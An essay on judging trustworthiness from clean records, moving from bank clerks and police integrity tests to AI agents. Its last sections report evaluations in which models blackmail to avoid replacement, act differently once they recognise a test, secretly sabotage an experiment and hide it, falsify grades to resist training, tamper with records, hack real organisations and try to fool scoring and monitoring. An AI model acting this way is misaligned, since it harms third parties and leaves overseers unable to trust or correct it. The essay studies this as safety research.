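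Suppose the bank tests 1,000 clerks, of whom 100 are opportunists, and the test catches 60 of them. It also catches nine of the 900 others, who perhaps put the money aside to report and then forgot. Of the 931 clerks who pass, 40 are opportunists, so a pass lowers the manager's estimate of the chance that a clerk is an opportunist from 10% to about 4.3%, while a failure raises it to about 87%. Passing this one-afternoon test lowers his estimate almost as much as 100 clean months in a job where an opportunist steals about once in 100 months, which lowered it to 3.9%.

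The test is much less informative if opportunists recognise it. If half of them do, and report the surplus, it catches only 30, and 70 of the 961 clerks who pass (about 7.3%) are opportunists. Repeating the test helps much only if different opportunists recognise it each time. If the same half recognise every test, a second pass lowers the share only to about 6.2%, and no number of further tests will bring it below 5%.

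### Police integrity tests

Police forces have the longest experience of such tests. Officers who take bribes seldom attract complaints, because both sides want to keep the bribe secret, and an officer who steals from a crime scene may have no witness. *Police Integrity Testing* (2021), a brief from DCAF, a Geneva centre for security governance, traces the method to New York's Knapp Commission of the early 1970s. The city's police department expanded its use of the method after another corruption inquiry led it to rebuild its Internal Affairs Bureau in 1993.

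In *Preventing Police Corruption*, Newham (2003) recorded how the bureau's chief, Charles Campisi, described its methods. For a random test, the bureau chooses a place and tests whichever officers turn up. It might stage a car accident, send the driver off for treatment and leave an officer to list the car's contents, which include cash and a hidden camera. After a series of thefts near a hospital, an undercover officer dressed as a nurse handed a passing policeman a bag that somebody had supposedly left behind. It held a newspaper, a half-read book, shopping coupons and cash. The bureau included such details because officers quickly suspected anyone who gave them a "lost wallet" full of money.

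The bureau runs targeted tests on officers it already suspects, and a test can take weeks. Two undercover officers rent a flat, pose as a married couple and stage several quarrels, so that the suspect gets used to being called there. On the suspect's last visit, the husband has fled, and the wife finds an excuse to leave the suspect alone with money and valuables.

U4's *The efficacy of undercover integrity testing in preventing corruption*, a review by an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, collects results from several countries.

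| Programme | Kind of test | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1996 review | Random | 355 | No crimes, 7 breaches of procedure |
| New York, 1996 review | Targeted | 45 | 12 crimes, 1 breach of procedure |
| New South Wales, 1996–99 | Targeted | 90 | 37% failed, 27% passed, the rest unresolved |
| Romania, 2007–10 | Both | 118 | 28% of those tested failed |
| Romania, 2011–13 | Both | 206 | 16% failed |
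| Hungary, ten years | Both | 8,830 | 137 led to criminal or administrative proceedings |

Targeted tests should produce more failures, and a pass is less reassuring, because the people tested have already attracted suspicion. If half the suspects are corrupt, and the test works as well as the one at the bank, a suspect who passes still has a 29% chance of being corrupt. Some targeted tests still catch few people. New York also sent officers to staged incidents where undercover colleagues insulted them to see if they would turn violent. City Journal's *Good Cops* reports that only four officers failed in roughly 90 such incidents over a year, although the bureau mostly chose officers it thought were quick to anger.

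The random tests in New York are harder to interpret. None of the 762 officers tested committed a crime. Campisi thought only a small percentage of officers were corrupt, and gave 1% as an example. If 1% of officers would steal and the tests caught 60% of those, the chance that all 762 would pass is about 1%. If the tests caught only 10%, the chance is about 47%. The clean result could therefore mean that the force was very honest or that the tests were poor at catching dishonest officers.

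There is some evidence that New York's random tests were poor. U4 reports that only 3% of them in 1996 were of the most complex type, compared with 36% of the targeted tests. Officers in random tests were also less likely to notice the cash or drugs, and those who didn't notice hadn't resisted a temptation. In its *Fifth Annual Report of the Commission* (2001), the city's Commission to Combat Police Corruption concluded from a sample of tests in 1998 and 1999 that the random scenarios had become too routine and that officers might recognise them. The police department replied that its tests were realistic, and that even an easily recognised test would deter misconduct.

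### Deterring officers or judging them

The department had reason to say that the tests deterred misconduct, because an officer who has spotted one knows that the next unattended bag could be another. The bureau kept the number of tests secret and never told officers that they had passed. A survey by Columbia University found that officers believed there were about 6,000 tests a year, when the real number was about 1,000 in a force of 55,000. Campisi recalled that the bureau was delighted when a union leader threatened to warn his members about the tests and tell them always to follow the regulations.

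But the better a programme deters misconduct, the less each pass shows about an officer's honesty, just as a clean record shows less when controls are good. An officer who treats every bag as a possible test will hand in all of them, whether he is honest or not.

The tests' deterrent effect is also hard to measure. Serious complaints against New York officers fell by half over the bureau's first ten years, but the bureau changed much else in that time. Romania's failure rate fell from 28% to 16%, but officials may have become more honest or better at spotting tests, or the authorities may have tested different people. Moldova provides more direct evidence of a change in conduct. It introduced tests in August 2014, and officials reported 158 bribe offers and similar approaches in the last four and a half months of the year, up from 18 in the months before. Reporting a bribe is the safe choice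 for anyone who thinks the person offering it might be an undercover agent.

According to U4, traffic police in Hungary adapted to staged tests by demanding bribes from more foreign drivers, who were unlikely to be undercover officers. This displacement leaves officers with clean test results even though they still take bribes.

### Entrapment, morale and abuse

Critics object that a test may create the offence it detects. New York allows the bureau to give an officer the opportunity to commit a crime, but not to entice or coerce him. In 2011, an Australian parliamentary committee heard a similar principle, that the person tested must have an equal chance to pass or fail. Australian law has no defence of entrapment, but a court may exclude evidence from a test that induced the offence.

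The rule matters for accuracy as well as fairness. Suppose the auditor at the bank tempts the clerks so strongly that 10% of those who aren't opportunists take the money, instead of 1%. Opportunists would make up 4.7% of the clerks who passed, almost the same as before, but only 40% of those who failed, compared with 87%. The bank would dismiss 90 people who might never have stolen in their ordinary work.

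The Australian police union told the inquiry that officers who are always worried about being watched can't trust one another, and that a corrupt senior officer could use a staged test to get rid of a whistleblower. A Western Australian superintendent with 31 years' service thought officers would complain about random tests at first and then get over it. In New York, some officers reportedly became paranoid about handling valuables at work. Cost was another objection, since a dedicated federal police unit would have cost about 8 million Australian dollars. The committee had already decided in favour of targeted tests.

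Prenzler and Ronken (2001), in *Police Integrity Testing in Australia*, found that legal, ethical and practical worries had kept Australian forces from using random tests, except for drugs and alcohol. They still thought random tests might be useful for auditing behaviour. Targeted tests can't do this, because testing suspects doesn't show how common corruption is in the whole force. The manager has the same gap in his knowledge, since his 10% is a guess.

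Kenya's revenue authority uses test results much as the manager would. A committee decides which officers have shown high integrity, and those officers get preferential access to important cases and faster promotion. Officers who know this have an extra reason to look out for tests, just as prisoners hoping for parole have a reason to behave.

### Why start small

Raising the clerk's limit in steps involves no deception for her to detect. The money is real, and the bank accepts a small risk of losing it to learn more about how trustworthy she is. Prisons accept a similar risk for the same reason when they grant temporary release.

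Economists call this starting small. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other, set the stakes of their relationship together and decide over time whether to cooperate or betray. They begin with small stakes. According to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, this helps because somebody who would not gain from long-term cooperation may cheat early, while little is at stake. The summary's example is arms treaties. Countries usually disarm in phases, because one large agreement would be disastrous for a country that kept to it while the other cheated.

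The hidden enemy in Sobel's model waits until somebody trusts him with a lot, so gradual access exposes an opportunist early only if she has a reason not to wait. That depends on how fast the stakes rise and how patient she is. Suppose a bank lets a clerk sign alone for $100 in the first month, then raises the limit every month until it passes $500,000. She can steal up to the limit once before the bank dismisses her, and she doesn't care about losing her pay. If she is impatient and values $100 next month as much as $80 today, waiting is worthwhile only if the limit rises by more than 25% a month. A rise of just over 2% is enough if she is patient and values $100 next month as much as $98 today.

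| Monthly rise in the limit | Time to pass $500,000 | Impatient opportunist | Patient opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 months | Waits for the full sum | Waits for the full sum |
| 20% | 47 months | Steals $100 at once | Waits for the full sum |
| 1% | 71 years | Steals $100 at once | Steals $100 at once |

A slow schedule therefore exposes impatient opportunists cheaply, but no practical schedule would expose the patient ones.

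Watson found more encouraging results in *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), which looks at the best arrangements the partners could reach. The partners still generally start small, but good and bad ones separate quickly, and two good partners can come to cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at the start. Separation is slower in the 1999 model, which requires an arrangement that the partners would keep even if they could renegotiate it.

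### Gradual and all-or-nothing trust in the laboratory

Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, compared the two approaches in experiments with 684 participants. In each round a "sender" decided how far to trust a "receiver", who then either returned the trust or defaulted. The table gives the points each earned in the basic version, with the sender's first.

| Level of trust | Receiver returns it | Receiver defaults |
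|---|---|---|
| None | 24 and 15 (the receiver has no choice) | |
| Low | 32 and 22 | 20 and 42 |
| Medium | 44 and 36 | 12 and 72 |
| High | 56 and 42 | 0 and 80 |

Senders could choose any level of trust in the gradual game, but only none or high in the other. One receiver in eight was a computer that always returned the trust, and everyone knew this.

If all the human receivers cared only about points, in theory they would default on low trust about 73% of the time at the first opportunity. The rest of the time, they would return it to look trustworthy, then default when the sender offered more. Returning low trust once would thus raise the chance that a receiver was trustworthy from 12.5% to about 34%. In practice, senders tended to start small, and those who followed the predicted strategy earned more than the others.

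But the gradual game raised the players' combined earnings in only one of the four versions that Kartal and colleagues tried. In that version, three of the eight receivers were computers that always defaulted, and senders gained relatively little when a receiver returned their trust. Many senders would not risk high trust, so small steps made cooperation possible. In the other versions, most senders were willing to trust fully from the start, and the gradual option either made no difference or reduced combined earnings. At low trust, trustworthy receivers earned 22 points a round when they could have earned 42.

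Honest clerks would similarly lose out if the bank made them wait years for full responsibility, and the wait would be hard to justify if nearly all of them were honest and the sums were modest. In Kartal and colleagues' model, though, having the option to build trust gradually never leaves the sender worse off. A bank that could lose $500,000 would probably still want that option.

Kartal and colleagues add that gradual steps suit open-ended relationships best, because the sender has less reason to raise the stakes when the end is known. They cite an experiment by Brown and colleagues in which employers and workers dealt with each other for a fixed number of rounds, and the successful pairs had high wages and high effort from the start.

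### The step that nobody can try first

Under either method, a clean result is evidence about stakes like those already tried. Suppose again that a clerk plans to stay 100 months and would lose only her extra $1,000 a month if she stole. The bank lets her sign alone for $500 in the first year, $5,000 in the second and $50,000 in the third. If she is an opportunist, she steals nothing in those three years, because even at the end of the third she would give up $64,000 in extra pay. In the fourth year, the bank raises the limit to $500,000 and she steals that much. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction*, an extended abstract on the same problem, makes the general point that reputation stops restraining an agent once the present stake is large enough compared with what is still to come.

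The three years at lower limits would still screen out some opportunists. Suppose 70 of every 100 opportunists are short of money or about to leave, and steal at one of those limits. The manager's estimate of the chance that a clerk is an opportunist then falls from 10% to about 3.2% for a clerk who reaches the fourth year. But every opportunist still in the group has passed up $50,000, and the bank is about to give her access to ten times as much.

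In a staged test, the bank can tempt the clerk with more money than it would risk by giving her real access. It could let her believe that she alone controls a $500,000 account and secretly block any payment out of it. But she might find such carelessness suspicious, as New York's officers did when somebody handed them a wallet. Police tests mostly avoid this by using ordinary sums. In one, an officer failed by taking $20 from the car of an undercover colleague who was pretending to be drunk. A $20 test looks natural but is little evidence of how someone would act with $500,000, and the larger the bait, the more likely it is that the clerk passes only because she recognised the test.

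A small bank might not survive losing $500,000. It can't find out beforehand what a clerk would do with sole control of that much money, because the only real test is to give it to her. If the bank keeps requiring a second signature on large payments, it doesn't have to run that test.

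## Judging AI agents whose options have been limited

A bank can require a second signature indefinitely, but companies that use AI agents have a stronger reason to drop such controls. An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that takes many steps, such as running code or sending email, to reach a goal somebody has set. It saves little work if a person must approve each step. Developers first test agents in closed environments where the agents can do little harm. Good conduct in these tests is much of the evidence developers have when they decide how much access to allow.

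### The agent as an insider

Martin and Mercer think security officers' experience with staff can help with AI agents. They point out that their definition of an insider still works if "entity" replaces "person".

Some of the checks employers make before trusting someone have rough equivalents for AI systems. The closest equivalent to a CV is the model card, in which the developer describes what a model is for and how it performed in tests. An employer can also run its own tests and look into the model's training data. AI systems have no criminal records, but Martin and Mercer suggest that a body such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) could start keeping them. Most measures for existing staff can be applied to AI systems almost unchanged.

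They also give two reasons to be wary of a good record. Users may come to trust a system that is nearly always right, and so miss one very damaging falsehood. And an organisation may test an upgrade less carefully than the original, although new training data can change how the system behaves, so the original's record may not apply to the upgrade.

In June 2026 Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published a plan that treats its own agents as possible rogue insiders, though its staff see limits to the comparison. *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its security chief, John Flynn, thinks permissions tied to job roles can break down, because one agent may do tasks that belong to several jobs. At a bank, for example, one agent might enter payments, approve them and reconcile the accounts, tasks that banks divide among different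 employees.

### A friend who has never had the chance

Some options are too dangerous to offer even once. A developer might want to know whether an agent would cut off a country's electricity if it could. The only complete test is to give the agent control of the grid, which is a larger version of the small bank's problem with the $500,000 account. Developers have to train and test agents on safe options and rely on good conduct carrying over to dangerous ones, and they may not get a second try if it doesn't. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes" in a 2025 essay on controlling the motivations of advanced AI.

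Carlsmith thinks this might not be so difficult on its own. He is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, even if Bob has never had one. Engineers have also got some complex projects right on the first attempt, such as the moon landing. And an agent needs to refuse only the dangerous options it will actually face, not every imaginable one.

Confidence in Bob can't come from his record if he has never had a chance to kill anyone, because that record would be like the clerk's months in the vault. Bob has probably had many chances, since anyone who has cooked for a friend, driven him home or walked behind him on a cliff path could have killed him. But if Bob has had 300 such chances and taken none, the rule of three shows only that he takes fewer than one in 100, and most people are far more confident in their friends than that. Most of those chances also carried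 a risk of prison, so an opportunist would have passed them up too.

Most of the confidence must therefore come from knowledge of people in general. If one friend in a million would kill when he could get away with it, Carlsmith could be 99.9999% sure that Bob would not, before considering anything Bob has done. He also knows that Bob would gain nothing by killing.

Developers have no such base rate for AI systems. No earlier group of systems has had the options that worry Carlsmith, so nobody knows whether one in a million would take them or one in two. Whether a system would gain anything by taking them depends on goals that its developers can't observe directly. The example of Bob therefore shows that people can be justifiably confident about conduct they have never tested if they know a lot about the kind of creature involved, but it gives no reason to think that anyone knows that much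 about AI.

Carlsmith lists five things that make the problem harder for AI. Developers can't always tell whether an agent behaved well in a safe test, and even when they can tell, they can't always get it to behave well. They can't test for conditions that don't exist yet. The system may work against the tests, and its internal workings are hard to understand. Safe tests also become scarcer as a system's abilities grow, because a system that is very good at hacking or persuasion has dangerous options almost everywhere.

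He is hopeful mainly because developers can study an AI system far more thoroughly than anyone can study a person. They can test it in a huge variety of situations, work out which detail triggers bad conduct, and repeat the tests after each change in training. He thinks AI systems may soon have been tested much more than the people we trust most. He adds that the final standard is whether we know enough to expose a system to a catastrophic option, not whether we know as much about it as we do about trusted people.

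### What 10,000 clean tests are worth

Several differences between an agent and an employee affect how much a clean record shows, and they point in both directions.

| Difference from a human employee | Effect on a clean record |
|---|---|
| Developers can run thousands of tests quickly | More informative, because rare misconduct has time to appear |
| All copies of a model are identical | More informative, because testing one copy tests them all |
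| Developers can inspect a model's written reasoning and internal activity | More informative, because they may spot a bad plan that came to nothing |
| A model may recognise a test | Less informative, because its conduct may differ elsewhere |
| Developers keep updating models | Less informative, because the record belongs to an older version |
| A model may have abilities no employee had | Less informative, because it may have options nobody thought to test |

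Martin and Mercer think that testers with enough resources might evaluate a language model in a day, while a sound judgment of a person takes much longer. But if one copy of a model is an opportunist, so are all its identical copies. A bank with 1,000 clerks, each with a 10% chance of being an opportunist, can expect about 100 opportunists. If it instead uses 1,000 copies of one agent with a 10% chance of being an opportunist, it will have either none or 1,000.

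Inspection also has limits. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but researchers have found, Kahn notes, that this text doesn't always match what the model is doing. Google DeepMind therefore also proposes monitoring the patterns of activity inside the network.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and the agent misbehaves in none of them. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 0.03% on its rate of misbehavior per task. If customers then give the agent a million similar tasks a day, that ceiling allows 300 incidents daily. The developer would need three million clean tests to lower it to one incident a day.

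If the agent recognises 9,000 of the 10,000 tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 1,000 count. The upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour then rises to 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents a day. If none of the tests offered the option that worries the developer, none of them count, as with the clerk.

### The same opportunity with and without a motive

Some employees turn on their employer when they are about to leave, but in early 2025 Martin and Mercer thought an AI system was unlikely to become hostile solely because somebody was about to switch it off.

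An experiment later that year gave them reason to reconsider. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes tests of 16 models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude models. Each model ran a fictional company's email system and could send messages without approval. It found emails revealing an executive's affair. In some versions, other emails showed that the same executive was going to replace the model that day. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to stop him.

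The researchers varied the models' motive for blackmail. One version had no threat and no conflict, and another had only the threat of replacement. A third combined that threat with a goal, such as serving American interests, that the company had abandoned. The table shows how often five of the models used blackmail. The last two columns each come from 100 runs per model.

| Model | No threat or conflict | Threat of replacement | Threat and conflicting goal |
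|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 86% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 78% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0% | 1% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 15% |

The models had the same opportunity in every situation, since they always knew about the affair and could send email. The perfect record in the first column was accurate for that situation but did not predict how the models behaved in the other two. It also did not show the large differences between the models, which appeared only when they had a motive. This fits Wikström's view better than the view that opportunity is enough.

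How often a model committed one kind of misconduct was a poor guide to how often it committed another. In a separate scenario, a model could leak a military contractor's secret blueprints to a rival company that shared its goal. Qwen3-235B leaked them in 76% of runs but blackmailed someone in only 9% of the blackmail runs, while the rates for Grok 3 Beta were 37% and 80%. The comparison isn't exact, because the blackmail runs included a threat to replace the model and the leaking runs did not.

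These rates don't estimate how often models misbehave at work. The researchers rewrote the scenario repeatedly to make two of the Claude models misbehave, and removed every harmless way out. Anthropic reported that models generally preferred ethical means when they had them, and it knew of no case of this misbehavior outside a simulation. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, which is still far too high for the instruction to serve as a safeguard.

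### Models that recognise tests

In another version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in a test or in real use, and asked it to work out which before acting. In 500 runs, the model concluded that it was in a test 64.8% of the time, and it used blackmail in 6.5% of those runs. It concluded that the situation was real 21.4% of the time, and it used blackmail in 55.1% of those runs. It did not decide in the rest.

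A tester who saw only the first group would have underestimated the blackmail rate in the second by a factor of more than eight. But the researchers didn't assign the model's belief at random, so something else about a run, such as how seriously the model treated the threat, might have caused both the conclusion that the scenario was real and the blackmail. Anthropic also cautions that the model's stated conclusion may not have driven its conduct.

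The link between recognising a test and behaving well is weaker in later models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models 20 times each as a research agent at an AI company. The company had decided to go ahead with an experiment that raised concerns about AI welfare. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its runs and hid what it had done in 11. In 12 runs, more than any other model, it wrote that the situation might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight.

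*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post by Google DeepMind researchers, reports that Gemini usually behaved more safely when it recognised a test. The post also describes exceptions, such as runs in which the model concluded that it was being tested on its ability to deceive and that it ought to pass. Recognising a test may therefore cause a model to misbehave, whereas a police officer who recognises a staged test hands in the money.

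It is difficult to measure how often a model recognizes a test. Counting the runs in which a model writes that it may be in a test gives a minimum, because a model may recognize a test without writing this down. Researchers can also show a model a test and a real task side by side and ask which is which. One of the Gemini researchers expected this method to give higher figures but considered them an upper limit, since picking the test out of a pair is easier than noticing one on its own.

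Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Lynch and colleagues found their new cases by searching for other situations in which models misbehave, so good results on the old tests had not ruled out misbehavior elsewhere. Ten of the 12 models never interfered in secret across 200 runs, but each had only 20 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of secret interference as high as about 14%. The search had concentrated on a few models, so the others may have weaknesses that a different scenario would expose.

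### Staged tests and ordinary work at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind tested Gemini models in two ways in 2026. *Gram* (2026) describes the first, which used 17 simulated scenarios that gave the models a reason to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, and in up to 8% when the testing software provoked them more strongly. The researchers attributed many of these cases to "overeagerness", meaning that the models played a role too enthusiastically or pursued their goal too hard.

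Small details strongly affected how the models behaved. In one scenario, a model asked to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it sabotaged the work in 6.2% of runs. When the researchers removed a sentence about wiping the model, the rate fell to 0.2%. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers argued that such sensitivity is itself a fault, because nobody can keep every troublesome phrase out of a model's work.

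The second method resembles New York's police integrity tests. The researchers gave models coding tasks from the company's real safety research, in which a model could weaken a safeguard that an honest worker would have no reason to touch. In one, the model reviewed a series of changes, including an upgrade to the software that watches for scheming models. A dishonest model might look for an excuse to cancel the upgrade. The researchers added no weaknesses to the code, so the temptation came from the task itself and the model had fewer clues that it was being tested. In some runs they also gave the model a hidden goal, to see whether the test would catch a model that had one.

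The researchers concluded that current Gemini models do not appear to be "coherently misaligned", meaning that they don't consistently pursue harmful aims of their own. But prompts could lead the models into sophisticated scheming, and the researchers considered overeagerness a real risk when agents work on their own. Google was testing its own product, so an outside test would carry more weight.

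Google DeepMind also has evidence from ordinary work, where there is no test to recognise. Kahn reports that it built a system to review what its coding agents do and pass anything suspicious to a person. Across about a million tasks, most of the events it flagged came from an agent misreading what somebody wanted or trying too hard to achieve it, not from hostile intent. The company did not say how many events that was, or what explained the rest. The system would also have been less likely to flag a careful saboteur, so the sample favours clumsy mistakes.

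### When agents could reach more than intended

The most serious evidence comes from tests in which agents had more options than their testers realised. In July 2026 AISI was comparing seven models on a hacking exercise in a simulated network. It had deliberately left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour.

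AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, and it can't be sure when the agents treated the situation as real rather than as part of the exercise.

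| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The five other models had about nine runs each, and nine clean runs are consistent with a true misconduct rate as high as 28%, so the table can't show that these models are safer. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts and messages that earlier agents had left behind.

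AISI explained that it had judged the risk of the open connection acceptable with earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as the models' abilities grew. Like the engineers who reused the Ariane 4 software, it relied on a record from conditions that no longer applied. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier experience had not shown that this was necessary.

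The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although the test was supposed to keep them apart. METR's Ajeya Cotra told Platformer that most of the attackers were trying to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it, rather than looking for the test answers. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

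Also in July, Anadolu Agency reported that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* describes an earlier Anthropic case in which Claude Mythos Preview left its test environment after a simulated user told it to, but did not attack anybody outside.

METR also catalogues cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. The June 2026 edition of its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44, and 25 of them involved both going beyond the task and some form of deception. The catalogue leaves out tests that researchers designed to provoke misconduct.

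The catalogue can't show how common such cases are or which company's agents are worst. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published reports, three from OpenAI's, and two from companies that asked to remain anonymous. A developer that looks for misconduct and publishes what it finds will have more cases in the catalogue than one that does neither, just as an area can seem to have more crime because its police record more of it.

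Martin and Mercer predicted in RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* that AI insiders would be harder to find than human ones. The catalogue gave some reason to doubt this. No agent in its 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased its own logs, so METR thought routine monitoring could have caught them all. But METR later warned, on its *Updates* page in October 2026, that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Later that month it announced that two researchers had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and had found several new weaknesses.

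### Opportunism, error and eagerness

Some of the evidence fits an opportunist. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail far more often when it concluded that the situation was real. In one run of the research scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that cancelling the experiment openly would alert the team, who would probably restart it. It then interfered in secret.

Much of the rest doesn't fit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took enormous risks to fool a scoring system that, according to Platformer, never checked the records they were worried about. AISI's agents were trying to finish the exercise they had been given, and most of the events Google DeepMind flagged were mistakes or overeagerness. In Lynch and colleagues' research scenario, the other models that interfered nearly always told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs. An employee who blocks a project without permission and then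 reports himself is a nuisance, but he isn't waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

Lynch and colleagues also tested obedience. A fictional company founder who had paid himself $35,000 asked an agent to help him close the firm and tidy its records. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, and GPT-5.5 in 13, although neither model gained anything by it. In some runs, GPT-5.5 instead leaked the founder's files to warn his investors.

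Neither greed nor error explains a fourth result. Lynch and colleagues asked models to grade transcripts in which another model had refused an order on ethical grounds. The correct grade was always "non-compliant". When told that this grade would train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong grade 85.6% of the time. When told that the wrong grade would have that effect, it gave the wrong grade 16.7% of the time. It falsified the grades on purpose, apparently to protect conduct it considered right. Wikström, who thinks that people follow their own moral rules more than their interests, would find this easier to explain than Becker would.

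Martin and Mercer would object to much of this vocabulary. They argue that language models lack the self-awareness that deceit requires, and that apparent scheming comes from patterns in the training data and ambiguous instructions. The bank loses the same money whether or not they are right, but the cause of the behavior determines how much a clean record shows about trustworthiness. Investigators can look for the cause by running the same model again with one detail changed, which people who study embezzlers can't do. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* reports that METR wants outside experts to have enough access to do this after serious incidents.

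An opportunist that recognises tests can pass any number of them. An overeager agent doesn't wait for a safe moment, so its faults should appear in testing if the tests include whatever triggers them. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push agents towards breaking the rules. Suppose an agent never oversteps on ordinary tasks but does so on one in five of the tasks it can't solve by permitted means. It will pass 10,000 ordinary tests. If the developer adds 20 tasks of the second kind, the chance that it oversteps on none of them is about 1.2%.

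The developer has to think of adding them. Some of AISI's agents wrongly concluded that there was no permitted solution, but only because the instructions contained a mistake.
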